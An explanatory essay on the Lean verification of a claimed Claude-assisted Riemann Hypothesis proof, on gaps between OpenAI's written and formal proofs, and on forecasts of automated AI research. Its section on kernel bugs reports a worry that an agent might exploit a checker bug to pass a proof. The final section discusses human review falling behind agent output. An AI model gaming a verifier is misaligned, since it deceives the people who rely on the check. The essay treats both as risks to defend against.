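Code reviewers fall behind because they have to read whatever the agents write. In mathematics, a program can check a proof instead, provided the proof is written in an exact enough language. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof has 17,374,215 lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs, in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct.

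Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for many values of *s* is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and which mathematicians extend to all other complex numbers except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that every other zero has real part 1/2. This matters because the zeros control how far the number of primes can stray from a smooth estimate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, for example, and the usual estimate is about 130 too high. If the hypothesis holds, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to.

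Alpöge worked on the proof for about six weeks. He adapted a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the argument uses a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers, and that Alpöge says he found a substitute. The breakthrough came late on 15 November. By then, in his words, Claude "far outpaced" him. His own account is the only evidence of who contributed what, and the announcement came the same week that Anthropic listed its shares. But anyone can download the proof and run a checker on it, so people can find out whether it is correct without trusting him or his employer.

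### How Lean checks a proof

A mathematician or an AI writes Lean in a convenient shorthand. A large program, the elaborator, expands the shorthand into very small steps, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks those steps one at a time. For example, if the library contains a theorem that *n*(*n* + 1) is even for every whole number *n*, a proof can apply it to 6 and conclude that 6 × 7 is even. The kernel puts 6 in place of *n* and compares the result with what the next step needs. If the elaborator makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result, so only the kernel has to be trustworthy.

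Every proof has to start from something. Mathlib rests on three axioms:

- Two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- Things that a definition treats as equivalent, such as 1/2 and 2/4, can count as one thing.
- It is always possible to choose an object from a collection that isn't empty.

Lean also accepts any further axiom an author declares, even "the Riemann Hypothesis is true", and lets the author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. A command that lists everything a theorem depends on reveals both. The remaining danger is that the formal statement might not mean what its title says, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that the kernel can't detect this.

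For the Riemann Hypothesis, that statement is short. Mathlib's version amounts to

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \neq 1,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every complex number *s*. It excludes 1 because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives zeta an arbitrary one there. A reader also has to trust the library's definition of zeta, since a wrong one could make the theorem easy and worthless. People wrote this part well before Alpöge's proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project, which also proved a classical theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions. A badly wrong definition would probably have made some of the known results impossible to prove.

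### The checks of 20 and 21 November

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean" eight days before the release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them in turn:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. |
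| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof. |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical. |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted it. |

Checking the statement and looking for hidden assumptions took a day, though Hindustan Times had expected that it could take weeks. It was quick because Alpöge had proved a statement that other people had already written and examined. If he had written his own, number theorists would first have had to work through his definitions.

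Andrew Sutherland of MIT did the best-documented search for hidden assumptions. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. His copies of 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte, so no one had altered a definition in them. The five theorems include a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta, but the joint certificate covers only the original hypothesis.

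In principle, the checkers also had to guard against a dishonest author. Lean code can run programs while it compiles, so a malicious file might interfere with the software that checks it. The communities therefore exported the proof as a plain list of steps, which can't run anything, and checked that list.

A kernel can still contain bugs. Joachim Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that people found few serious bugs for many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Some people then worried that an agent asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug instead. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless someone had asked it to, but he built con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false proof. Its correctness proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians do. Con-leche accepted Alpöge's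 proof in about three minutes, and nanoda, an older checker written in another programming language, accepted it in about 28 minutes.

Claude was involved in both the proof and its checking. Breitner used it on a forerunner of con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This is a less serious weakness than if Claude had been asked for its opinion of the proof, because the checkers are fixed programs, other people ran them too, and at least two existed before the proof did. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Sutherland puts the chance that something is wrong at about zero, which seems fair.

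### Twenty-four years of reading

At ten seconds a line, which is fast for mathematics, reading the proof would take about 48,000 hours. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years. A hundred people could finish in three months if they divided the files among them.

Human readers would be less reliable than the kernel, though. Suppose a proof of this length had one faulty line in every million, and careful readers caught 99% of the faults (both numbers are invented). There would be about 17 faults, and the readers would have about a 16% chance of missing at least one, which can be enough to invalidate the proof. Fatigue doesn't affect Nanoda, which checked the equivalent of about 10,000 lines a second.

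Formal proofs are much longer than ordinary ones, by a ratio called the de Bruijn factor, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) explains. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that a start-up's AI agents recently translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean, or about 2,100 lines a page. Using that as a rough ratio, Alpöge's proof would fill about 8,300 pages of ordinary mathematics.

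This is only a guess, because nobody knows how much of Claude's version is unnecessary. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly. News reports mention a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, but that is roughly the length of the Lean code if printed at about 70 lines per page. Alpöge has also apologised for a joke about the figure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026).

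### Oranges, and a proof with too few readers

Mathematicians had already seen proofs that referees couldn't fully check. The Kepler conjecture says that equal spheres can't be packed more densely than a greengrocer stacks oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees studied it for four years and would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales responded with a project to have a computer check every step, which ran from January 2003 to August 2014.

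In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist, asked Lean users to check one of his theorems. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, hardly anyone else knew the subject well enough to judge his argument. The Lean users had confirmed it after half a year.

In both cases people had worked out the argument for other people to read before a machine checked it, although even Scholze wasn't entirely sure of his, according to Xataka. Claude and Alpöge started with the machine-checked proof. Formal proof used to be too slow for that. In 2025 Floris van Doorn, a mathematician at Bonn, said that formalising one page of a textbook still took days or even weeks. Alpöge released his whole library five days after the breakthrough. Buzzard had planned to spend five years formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, and in April he laughed when someone asked whether AI would help. Leonardo de Moura, who created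 Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that AI did it in 11 days.

### A theorem that nobody understands yet

People have vouched only for a one-line statement, the definitions behind it, three axioms, and the checkers. No one has read the proof from beginning to end. Alpöge writes that he is presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", and warns that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

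According to Anthropic, Claude found a smaller result about the zeta function in August while trying to prove the hypothesis. Alpöge and a colleague examined the work to understand it while another member of staff formalised it with Claude. In November, by contrast, the formal proof came before people understood the argument.

James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said the computer is "way pickier than I am", so a proof that passes its check will very probably satisfy him. But he doesn't understand this proof yet and still has to work through it, he told the Associated Press, as reprinted in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*.

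Mathematicians can use some consequences of the proof without understanding it. Many theorems in number theory assume the generalised Riemann Hypothesis, and those that need only the version for Dirichlet L-functions are now proved without that assumption. But to solve another problem with the same ideas, someone has to work out what the ideas are, and the kernel doesn't help with that. Rubinstein has published a draft explanation, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

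The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the problem, has not decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, then at least two years' wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if a journal published the proof in January 2027, the institute couldn't consider the award before January 2029. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". But the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, defends the principles behind them, which it says concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". In the update, the institute also calls the announcement historic and looks forward to "a rigorous human understanding" of the hypothesis.

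That is a reasonable position for a body that wants people to learn mathematics, but it would be a poor reason to doubt the theorem. The institute's rules treat acceptance as evidence of correctness because, until recently, mathematicians had no better evidence.

There may also be too many results for people to understand. Mehta mentions that OpenAI released 719 manuscripts of claimed results at once. If a specialist needed a month to understand each one, understanding them all would take about 60 years of specialists' time.

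### When the paper and the Lean code disagree

Alpöge published only Lean, so there was no written proof for readers to confuse with the checked one. OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof when it announced in September 2026 that it had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's seven. The equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI says it has proved that a solution can break down in finite time. Its version of the problem allows an outside force to act on the fluid, and mathematicians dispute whether the result answers the original question. De Moura says the Lean proof, several hundred thousand lines long, passed checkers that community members had built themselves.

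The computer check doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain why with a school-level example. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a short proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof they supplied factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0 instead of 1. Astra produced valid Lean by using the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Someone who saw only that the Lean version compiled would think that the written proof was sound.

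They then found mismatches in OpenAI's own work. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns a function *F* that repeats in two directions, and a second function, *N*⁻¹*F*, whose rate of change along a fixed line is *F*. The lemma limits the size of the second function and its first *m* derivatives:

$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

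The paper's proof requires control of four more derivatives of *F* than it recovers, while the Lean version requires five. Both break *F* into waves. For a wave of frequency *k*, taking *m* derivatives multiplies its size by up to about *k*<sup>m</sup>, and undoing *N* can multiply it by another factor of *k*. Controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* divides the size by about *k*<sup>m+4</sup>, which leaves *k*<sup>−3</sup>, or *k*<sup>−4</sup> with five extra derivatives. In two dimensions the waves have a finite sum whenever the exponent is below −2, so both arguments look workable.

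The paper's stronger bound may therefore be correct, but Lean has checked only the weaker one. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say that the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the paper contains an error, but they say that people still have to referee the written proof.

They also show that, in general, translating mathematical text faithfully into a formal language is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case over all possible texts, so it is still possible to compare one lemma with one piece of code. When they asked Astra to look for the discrepancy in Lemma 8.6, it found it in under three and a half minutes. Written explanations of the Riemann proof could likewise be wrong in places even though the theorem is right.

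### The Yang–Mills manuscript

A third Clay problem concerns Yang–Mills theory, the kind of quantum theory physicists use for the forces inside atomic nuclei. It asks for a rigorous construction of the theory and a proof that its lightest particle has a positive mass. OpenAI gave a group of outside experts a 1,147-page manuscript and publicised its claims. The group withheld the manuscript for about a month, saying it had a responsibility to check the work carefully before distributing it, then released everything after critics objected.

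*The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a hostile blog post on a Columbia University site, argues that the delay left OpenAI's claims standing while nobody outside the group could examine them. It also says the group's review mainly confirmed that the Lean code matches the written claims. Bastounis and colleagues found that this check was missing for Navier–Stokes.

Such a match is still not enough if the claims have misleading names. OpenAI described one part of the manuscript as giving a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of elementary particles. According to the post, the construction has nothing to do with the Standard Model because it has no Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. The critic also denies that the manuscript solves half of the Clay problem. The post is one angry critic's view, but a physicist can settle the point about the Higgs field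 by reading the definitions. The kernel can't settle it because it treats "Standard Model" only as a label.

The Riemann Hypothesis left unusually little room for this kind of dispute, because mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for more than a century and its formal statement fits on one line.

### What other fields would have to write down

FrontierMath's programs compare final answers with a key, so they can't check answers to a question nobody has answered yet. A proof checker instead needs an exact statement, a complete list of permitted assumptions, and rules that settle whether each step follows from earlier ones. Mathematics has all of these, and later events can't make a theorem false. Some mathematical statements are also far shorter than their proofs, so people can check the one-line statement of the Riemann Hypothesis themselves and leave the 17 million lines of proof to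 a machine.

Engineers similarly prove that chip designs behave as intended, and researchers in France have used the method to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. De Moura recalls that at Microsoft such a proof used to cost ten times as much as writing the program, so it was worthwhile only for critical software such as cryptography. If AI can write the proofs cheaply, many more programs could have them.

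Somebody would still have to write down what the program must do. In an invented example from Bodkin and colleagues' paper, a training program gave the median score to runs that broke down, although its designer believed that it left them out. Lean could have checked the requirement "No run that stopped early appears in the ranking" once someone had defined "run", "stopped early" and "ranking" in terms of the program's data. The AI could then write a proof of any length. But the team would have had to think of that requirement and every other one that mattered. If the list of requirements grew to thousands of pages, people would again have too much to read.

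Claims about the physical world are harder to prove. A checker could confirm that an AI shopkeeper's program never pays an invoice without a matching delivery record, but somebody has to open the box to see whether the record is true. A drug company could prove that its software carries out the planned statistical test correctly, but it would still need a trial to show that the drug prevents heart attacks, because a proof would require an exact description of the human body, and nobody has one.

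The French programmers could check their code against the law on family benefits, but a company run by AI would have no similar text defining fair treatment of its customers.

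## Forecasts of when AI will do research and run firms without people

Published forecasts of when AI will automate research range from 2027 to the middle of the century or later. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and they are also predicting different events.

### What each forecaster is dating

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system it describes would work "under human supervision", so people would still be involved even if OpenAI met the target. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the date "plausible" when he announced it in October 2025.

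The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes people within about two years. It now forecasts three milestones:

- An automated coder exists when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.
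- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all mental work, and could automate every white-collar job.

A company could have an automated coder and still employ programmers, because the definition depends only on which of the two the company would give up if it had to choose. For its forecast dates, the group assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

Surveys cover broader events. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, asks about a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a model car, among other things. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel about AI that outperforms a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median date assumes this happens before 2100, and would be later without that assumption. In 2023, AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers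 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when every occupation would be fully automatable.

The table also includes dates from two updates published by the AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The September paper is by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who call the extrapolations behind their date tentative.

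| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (target) |
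| Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and others, September 2026 | AI automates research projects that take months | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | first general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI outperforms professionals in all non-physical work | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | every occupation is fully automatable | 2116 |

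AI Impacts' two dates are 69 years apart, although machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. The fact that wording changed the answers this much suggests that the surveyed researchers had no settled view, so their medians are weak evidence about when either event will happen.

None of these forecasters gives a date for the first company that an AI runs without people, or for when people can no longer check AI's work. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for white-collar work comes closest to dating an AI-run company because it includes a chief executive's job, but an AI could be able to run a firm long before owners let it.

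### How one review brought the dates forward

In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland's median was about 2030, according to the blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*. By 10 November the whole group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

The main reason was METR's review of Anthropic, with its estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. AI's own contribution then multiplies the old pace by

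$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated from the new evidence in several ways. Extending the recent growth of "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments to run) in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI does point to late 2027, and employees' estimates of how much AI helps them point to mid-2028. All of these projections rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent.

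The group's August method for the automated coder shows how much depends on the starting point. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a factor of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a factor of 20 for an automated coder:

$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

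That gives May 2028. But a METR study of programmers found a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029.

METR's estimate of a doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. If the figure is 1.4, AI's own contribution would be about 1.3 times. According to thezvi, this is at the top of the range that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research, had expected for 2026.

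OpenAI's own figures show a much smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that its models have gained 16.4 points a year on the Epoch index since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024. That is 17% faster. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also find that higher spending explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain it.

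Lifland and colleagues probably moved their forecasts too far on evidence from one company, since outsiders can't see most of that evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time*, whose author is very worried about rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which seems more reasonable.

Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will be overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this view an outlier even among people who fear such outcomes, most of whom think the outcomes are more likely to be years away.

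### From a 16-hour task to a working month

METR's time horizons allow a simpler extrapolation. In March 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and a working month is about 167 hours. The number of doublings between them is

$$\log_2\frac{167}{16} \approx 3.4$$

The usual figure for the same model's 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, which leaves about 5.8 doublings. Counting from mid-March gives these dates:

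| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | January 2027 | August 2027 |
| 4 months (several later estimates) | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| 196 days (METR's trend since 2019) | January 2028 | April 2029 |

Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 4 hours, which would bring the last column forward by one to two and a half months.

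As a rough check, METR estimated the 50% horizon of September's GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, or a working week, on its new test suite. The horizon would have reached 61 hours by then with a doubling time of 89 days, 42 hours with four months and 29 hours with 196 days. This favours the middle row, although METR tested the two models on different tasks and Mythos's horizon may have been above 16 hours.

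Reaching three-month projects takes another 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, models would complete such projects half the time by November 2027 and 80% of the time by August 2028. The September paper's mid-2028 date falls between those dates.

All these dates assume a constant trend. In April 2025, the same calculation would have used o3's 110-minute horizon and a doubling time of 207 days, and given December 2028 as the date for month-long tasks. Growth then sped up. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one. At a steady four months per doubling, Mythos's successors would reach a one-year horizon in about April 2029, nearly a year after his median forecast, so he apparently expects growth to speed up further.

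It is also unclear how long a time horizon an automated coder needs. The AI Futures Project calls this a major weakness of forecasts based on time horizons, and isn't sure that any finite horizon would be enough.

### The same sum with OpenAI's own work

The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real work. OpenAI has published success rates for research tasks that its staff really gave to agents:

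| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's kind of curve to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which isn't much slower than on METR's tests. But it started so low that, at that rate, it would reach month-long tasks only in about May 2029.

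The same curves suggest that agents could complete tasks of about 13 minutes 80% of the time in March, and tasks of about 16 minutes in October. Agents became much better at the longer tasks, but the curves suggest that they hardly became more reliable on short ones. If the task length at 80% success kept growing at that rate, agents would complete month-long research tasks 80% of the time in about 2041.

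The 2041 date is too unreliable to plan around, because the calculation is extremely sensitive to small changes in the scores. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the date would be 2032. A lower score brings the date forward because it makes the curve steeper, which raises the estimate for short tasks. Staff may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the 50% and 80% dates are twelve years apart here, compared with about nine months in the middle row of the benchmark table.

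Whether 50% is enough depends on how hard the work is to check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that agents' work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

When a program can easily check the work, a 50% success rate may be enough. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons on such software tasks are about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. Twenty times METR's 16 hours is 320 hours, so AI can probably already do month-long tasks of this kind at that success rate.

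### The sceptics on timing

*The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 post on Gary Marcus's blog, argues that it makes little sense to rate a problem's difficulty by how long people need to solve it and then rate a model by the problems it gets right half the time. Across different kinds of work, human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. A person can read an unusual clock in seconds, but models that could write large programs failed at it. The objection is weaker for forecasts about software and AI research, because longer tasks within that kind of work do tend to be harder for models.

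Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the forecasts of when AI will do all white-collar work are probably much too early. But an automated AI researcher may not need the full range of human abilities. It doesn't have to drive a car or understand a kitchen, and if language models do fall short, it could help people find the method that replaces them.

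Naam's objection is harder to answer because it uses the companies' own records. He points out that if the gap between tests and real work stayed constant, even a hundredfold overestimate would delay automation by only about seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months each. But he argues that AI is improving more slowly at real work, so the gap is growing. OpenAI's figures support him at 80% success but much less at 50%. Redwood Research puts the gap at a factor of only two or three and doesn't think it is growing quickly, though its estimate doesn't use OpenAI's October data.

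The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, because much of the recent improvement came from multiplying the computation that companies spend on reinforcement learning and on answering each question, and they can't keep multiplying it at that rate. METR saw no evidence of a shortage of computation, data or ideas at Anthropic that would stop progress within the next 12 months, according to thezvi. This counts against Ord's forecast for 2027 but is weak evidence about 2029. METR isn't confident even about the next 12 months, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review.

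Slower growth in computation would matter most for forecasts that depend on a constant trend. If AI speeds up its own development, better ideas from AI researchers might make up for slower growth in hardware, but nobody has yet measured whether they can.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Some earlier forecasts were too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2025, after METR published its first horizons, some people on social media expected AI to do a reasonable job on most of the messiest mental tasks that take over an hour within 12 months. About a year later, OpenAI's agents were still failing at most of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks.

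Anthropic predicted that what it calls powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. The term roughly means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but judged it unlikely to come true. That judgement looks sound, given METR's conclusion in November that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

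Other forecasts have been too late. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers' median date for a program that could write a good high-school essay was 2026, but ChatGPT was writing passable ones by the end of 2022. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people became 13 years earlier. Redwood Research's author had expected AI's time horizons on easily checked tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but the estimate is now 20 times.

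The AI 2027 scenario has the best-documented record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. In November the same group announced that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be true because the first averages many quantities and the second covers only one. But people can call the scenario a success or a failure by choosing which finding to cite.

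OpenAI judged that Altman's prediction of an AI "intern" by September 2026 came true on time. Its definition of an intern was loose enough to include a system that still often needed people to step in.

In this small sample, forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress on tasks that a program or a quick reading can grade, and overestimated how quickly AI would replace people at messier work. Extrapolating from benchmarks to research without people involves both kinds of forecast, so the predicted date could be too late or too early.

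### Automated research and the end of checking

People could become unable to check AI's work before AI can do research by itself, because there could be too much of it to read. By October, agents at OpenAI were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work for each researcher every day, up from 0.5, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Suppose a researcher spends one hour reading for every ten hours of agent work. Reading would have taken 24 minutes a day at the earlier rate, and would take more than four and a half hours at the October rate. If the amount of agent work doubled again, reading would take about nine hours, longer than an eight-hour working day, even if the agents got no better at research.

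Better tools could delay the date when people can no longer check the work. If automated checks double the amount of work a person can cover in an hour of reading each time the agents' output doubles, the hours of reading needed stay the same. A company could also restrict a superhuman AI researcher to work whose results a program or an experiment can test, although this would exclude some of the most valuable research.

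People also have to be able to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. OpenAI's specialists say that people supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which the AI Futures Project cites, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. An OpenAI researcher said he still judges ideas better than the agents do, but wasn't at all sure how long that would last.
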